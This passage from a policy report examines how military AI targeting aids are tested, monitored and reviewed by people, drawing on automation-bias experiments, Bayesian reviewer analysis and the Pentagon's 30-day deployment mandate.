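The right interval depends partly on how much staff time the checks take. Suppose again that 1% of sites change use each year. If staff recheck each site every seven years, an average of 3.4% of entries will be wrong at any time. Yearly checks reduce that to 0.5%, but at 15 minutes a site, checking a file of 1,000 sites yearly takes 250 hours of work a year instead of about 36.

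Expiry dates don't catch stale data if the recheck relies on the old source. Staff reviewed the building at Minab several times after 2019 without correcting its entry, and each review could have given the entry a more recent date. The record should therefore list the evidence the reviewer used as well as the date.

A cross-check against a public map or a new image adds new evidence only if the source is independent. Two databases that copy from a third will agree even when all three are wrong. Old material can also look new by the time it reaches the user. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, though no single component seems to have failed.

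### New places, masked targets and unfamiliar inputs

To expose a spurious pattern, testers need examples in which the coincidence no longer holds. They can hold out all the data from one place or sensor, instead of a random selection of pictures, and test on that. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the Pentagon's usual scale, technology readiness levels, can miss the problem. The scale runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (a system proven in operation). An AI model can reach level 7 with a prototype in an operational environment, yet still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

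A drop in accuracy could come from a shortcut or from targets that look different in the new place, and masking tests like Shaya's help tell which. Masking is harder to apply to data about people. Fighters and their relatives may both call a known militant often, and call records have no separate background to mask.

Tests before deployment can't cover every condition, so some systems also need a run-time monitor, which raises an alert when an input looks unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which developers claim that the system is safe. They illustrate three kinds of gap with a car built to read European traffic signs:

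- A Chinese sign is outside the domain altogether.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in too few training images.
- Another European sign appears in the training images, but the model has failed to learn it.

A monitor that measures how far an input lies from the training data should catch the Chinese sign and may catch the rare one. It will probably miss the sign that the model failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training data.

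A monitor of this kind could have flagged the images taken from a new angle that the Air Force recogniser was given, and perhaps the striped trucks in Ukraine. It would have had no basis for flagging the small swarm that attacked the destroyer, or the school's entry, which looked like the entry for any other naval facility in the file.

### Johnson's four safety strategies

Johnson groups safety measures for AI systems, including military decision aids, into four strategies:

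- **Inherently safe design:** developers make the model understandable and remove variables that don't cause the outcome.
- **Safety reserves:** developers build in margins, check that the training data is accurate and representative, and allow enough time for training and validation.
- **Safe fail:** the system remains safe when something goes wrong, for example because operators can override it.
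- **Procedural safeguards:** users rely on measures outside the design, such as audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation.

Removing variables that don't cause the outcome should work against spurious patterns. The invented battery's model couldn't have relied on the radar's update interval if the interval hadn't been one of its inputs. But someone has to recognise the misleading variable first, and the model may still rely on another after that one is removed. When researchers evened out the ground's brightness in radar images, the networks went on using its texture.

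Under safe fail, Johnson proposes metacognition, in which a system would estimate the uncertainty of its own knowledge and outputs, look for anomalies and unfamiliar situations, record past failures, and predict when it is likely to perform badly. It would then alert the operators and return to manual operation. Johnson's 2022 talk presents no trial of such a system.

A system's estimate of its uncertainty may come from the same data as its error. A trigger based on confidence would seldom have worked for the Air Force's overconfident recogniser. A monitor that uses separate information, such as Shaya's check of the viewing angle or a comparison between two clocks, should do better.

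Fallback to manual control also assumes that people can take over. If a monitor returns 5% of 1,000 contacts to an operator who needs three minutes for each, the 50 contacts will take two and a half hours. If the enemy sends a new type of drone, the monitor may return a whole raid at once, when the crew has least time. Browne and Bailey want every program to have a fallback or a "kill switch". But switching off an air defence aid during an attack is also dangerous, and the operators, like the crew in Kuwait, may be no better informed than the software.

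### A second reader of the same file

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that decision aids cause harm indirectly, because a false identification hurts nobody until a person acts on it. They warn that this person may come to approve the aid's output passively. But even an attentive reviewer adds little protection if the only evidence is the same faulty file the aid used, as at Minab.

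Bayes' rule shows why:

Odds that an approved entry is wrong = odds before review × P(approve | wrong) ÷ P(approve | right)

Suppose 6.8% of entries are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the entry reads "naval facility" whether the site is still a base or has become a school, and so approves correct and incorrect entries at the same rate. As a result, 6.8% of the approved entries are still wrong, and adding more reviewers with the same information would not change that.

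Suppose the reviewer also has a recent image, which reveals 80% of changes of use but wrongly suggests a change at 5% of the other sites. When the image shows no change, the odds that the entry is wrong are multiplied by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, so only 1.5% of the approved entries are wrong. Out of 1,000 sites, the reviewer sends back about 101, of which 54 are real errors.

Pan and colleagues cite similar findings about groups of AI agents. A chain of agents that gets no new outside information can do worse than a single ideal decision-maker with the same information. Agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities overstates their combined reliability. Officers who all read the same file have much the same problem.

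These reviewers can still catch other mistakes. A lawyer can reject a strike that would be unlawful on the stated facts, and a planner can notice that two tasks need the same tank.

### Experiments on automation bias

The largest recent military experiment found that people trusted the software less than they trusted human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026) describes the work in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He did it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and it appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team built a detailed replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

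Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the aid, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

A wary officer may reject a machine's good recommendations along with its bad ones, so a lower approval rate doesn't show that officers are catching its mistakes. Extra detail could also do harm if it came from the same stale file as the target. A commenter on the blog wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. The result seems at odds with the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that early reports of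 reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In eight of the nine conditions, an adviser then offered an answer, right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their own. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from a nine-country survey in 2022.

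| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. They switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but a label such as "extensively tested" could mislead users once conditions have changed.

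The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they seem to have included nearly all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, whether or not the AI disagreed. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there would be about 524 such rounds, and the analysis includes 516. If rounds in which the AI agreed were included, a cadet who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice.

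The cadets' 77% accuracy in the practice rounds allows a rough correction. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, about 30 of the 229 were real rejections, out of about 59 chances to correct a mistake. Cadets would then have ignored good advice about half the time when they needed it. This still supports the paper's finding that they rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, but the estimate depends on a guess about their first answers.

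The experiment also used cadets, not experienced officers, and the researchers can't show that military training explains why the cadets differed from the public. It tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Some staff involved in the Minab strike reportedly relied on Maven in that second way.

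Experiments elsewhere give mixed results. In 2024, University of New South Wales researchers tested whether vision software that labels objects on a screen affected simulated decisions about whether to shoot, a project described in the Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*. The AI's input made no detectable difference, apparently because participants trusted their own eyes, but the Centre warns against assuming the same would happen in battle.

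In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by contrast, random advice from a robot reduced accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy. Bad advice may therefore be more likely to stop people from firing at an enemy than to make them fire at a civilian.

Radiologists were much more easily misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

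These radiologists had the image in front of them, so independent evidence is not always enough. The ten correct suggestions in a row may have made them less careful. That would fit a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reliable aid may therefore need more deliberate checking than a less reliable one, because its users have less reason to expect a mistake.

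Warning people that an AI may be wrong reduces their errors only somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of light and dark cells. On the patterns for which the AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. In a second phase, the three groups' error rates on these patterns were 24%, 15% and 6%, respectively.

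### Machines as a check on people

Taking decision aids out of targeting would not eliminate these errors. American planners mistargeted the Belgrade embassy without such software. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If so, the 290 people on board might have survived had the crew trusted the system more.

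Software can also run checks that people rarely have time for, such as the automatic map comparison some targeting experts have proposed. Shereshevsky considers it plausible that AI will improve the distinction between lawful and unlawful targets. In the invented file, a reviewer with a recent image still missed 14 of the 68 wrong entries. A map comparison that caught only half of those would leave 7, while another reader of the original file would catch none.

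The theoretical case for such aids is stronger than the published evidence. No armed force appears to have published a trial in which software caught more stale or mistaken targets than people did. In 2024, Maven's detectors were still less accurate than human analysts.

A more accurate aid could still do more harm if it led to many more strikes. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armies have often held back from lawful targets partly because they could not find or attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people identify 100 targets a year and an AI system identifies 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If the army struck them all, the error rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 180 to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. He presents this argument as theoretical, and it is uncertain whether armies without such aids would show more restraint.

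### Thirty days from release to deployment

The 30-day rule for adopting new frontier models comes from the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June, also mandated deployment within a month. One of its four pillars was assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. The memorandum ordered standard testing methods but put no office in charge of assurance and directed no money to it.

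The Pentagon has less capacity to test than it did before the mandate. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office began developing clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but none of them existed by mid-August, after their deadlines had passed.

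The Pentagon has good reason to move faster than it used to. Approval to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, but developers update frontier models every few months, so the approved version is often obsolete. Delay also leaves people with older tools or none. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the 30-day mandate but agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They think military advantage depends more on how widely a force can use AI than on who fields the most advanced system first.

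Browne and Bailey object that waiving a requirement doesn't produce engineers, computing power or test data. They also expect haste to be self-defeating, because operators will distrust and bypass a model if nobody knows how it fails. They accept that thorough testing may require thousands of simulated sorties and can slow deployment, but think the possible consequences of a failure in combat justify the delay.

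How much testing fits into a month depends on what the tests must show. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check each trial, the work takes 750 hours, or about 19 working days for five people. A small team could therefore test one task in one setting before the deadline. Testing ten settings, such as snow, jungle and jamming, would take ten such teams. Pan and colleagues add that test evidence may no longer hold after a change to the model, its data or its tools, so much of the work would have to be repeated with each release.

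Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up security approval without relaxing the evaluation of what a model can do. A model could join a network on provisional approval, with continuous monitoring. Independent testers would still have to compare it with human analysts before anyone used it for targeting, and repeat the tests for each new version.

CSET gives more of the responsibility to commanders and their units. Commanders would set the time, place and conditions for using an aid, and operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations. Units would renew their certification regularly, and each would have a responsible AI officer to record incidents and harm.

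Kane and Chaudhry also want experiments that measure how closely operators examine recommendations at the pace of real operations. The West Point cadets worked quickly, but each had only ten aircraft to classify, and the median time for the whole survey was 12 minutes.
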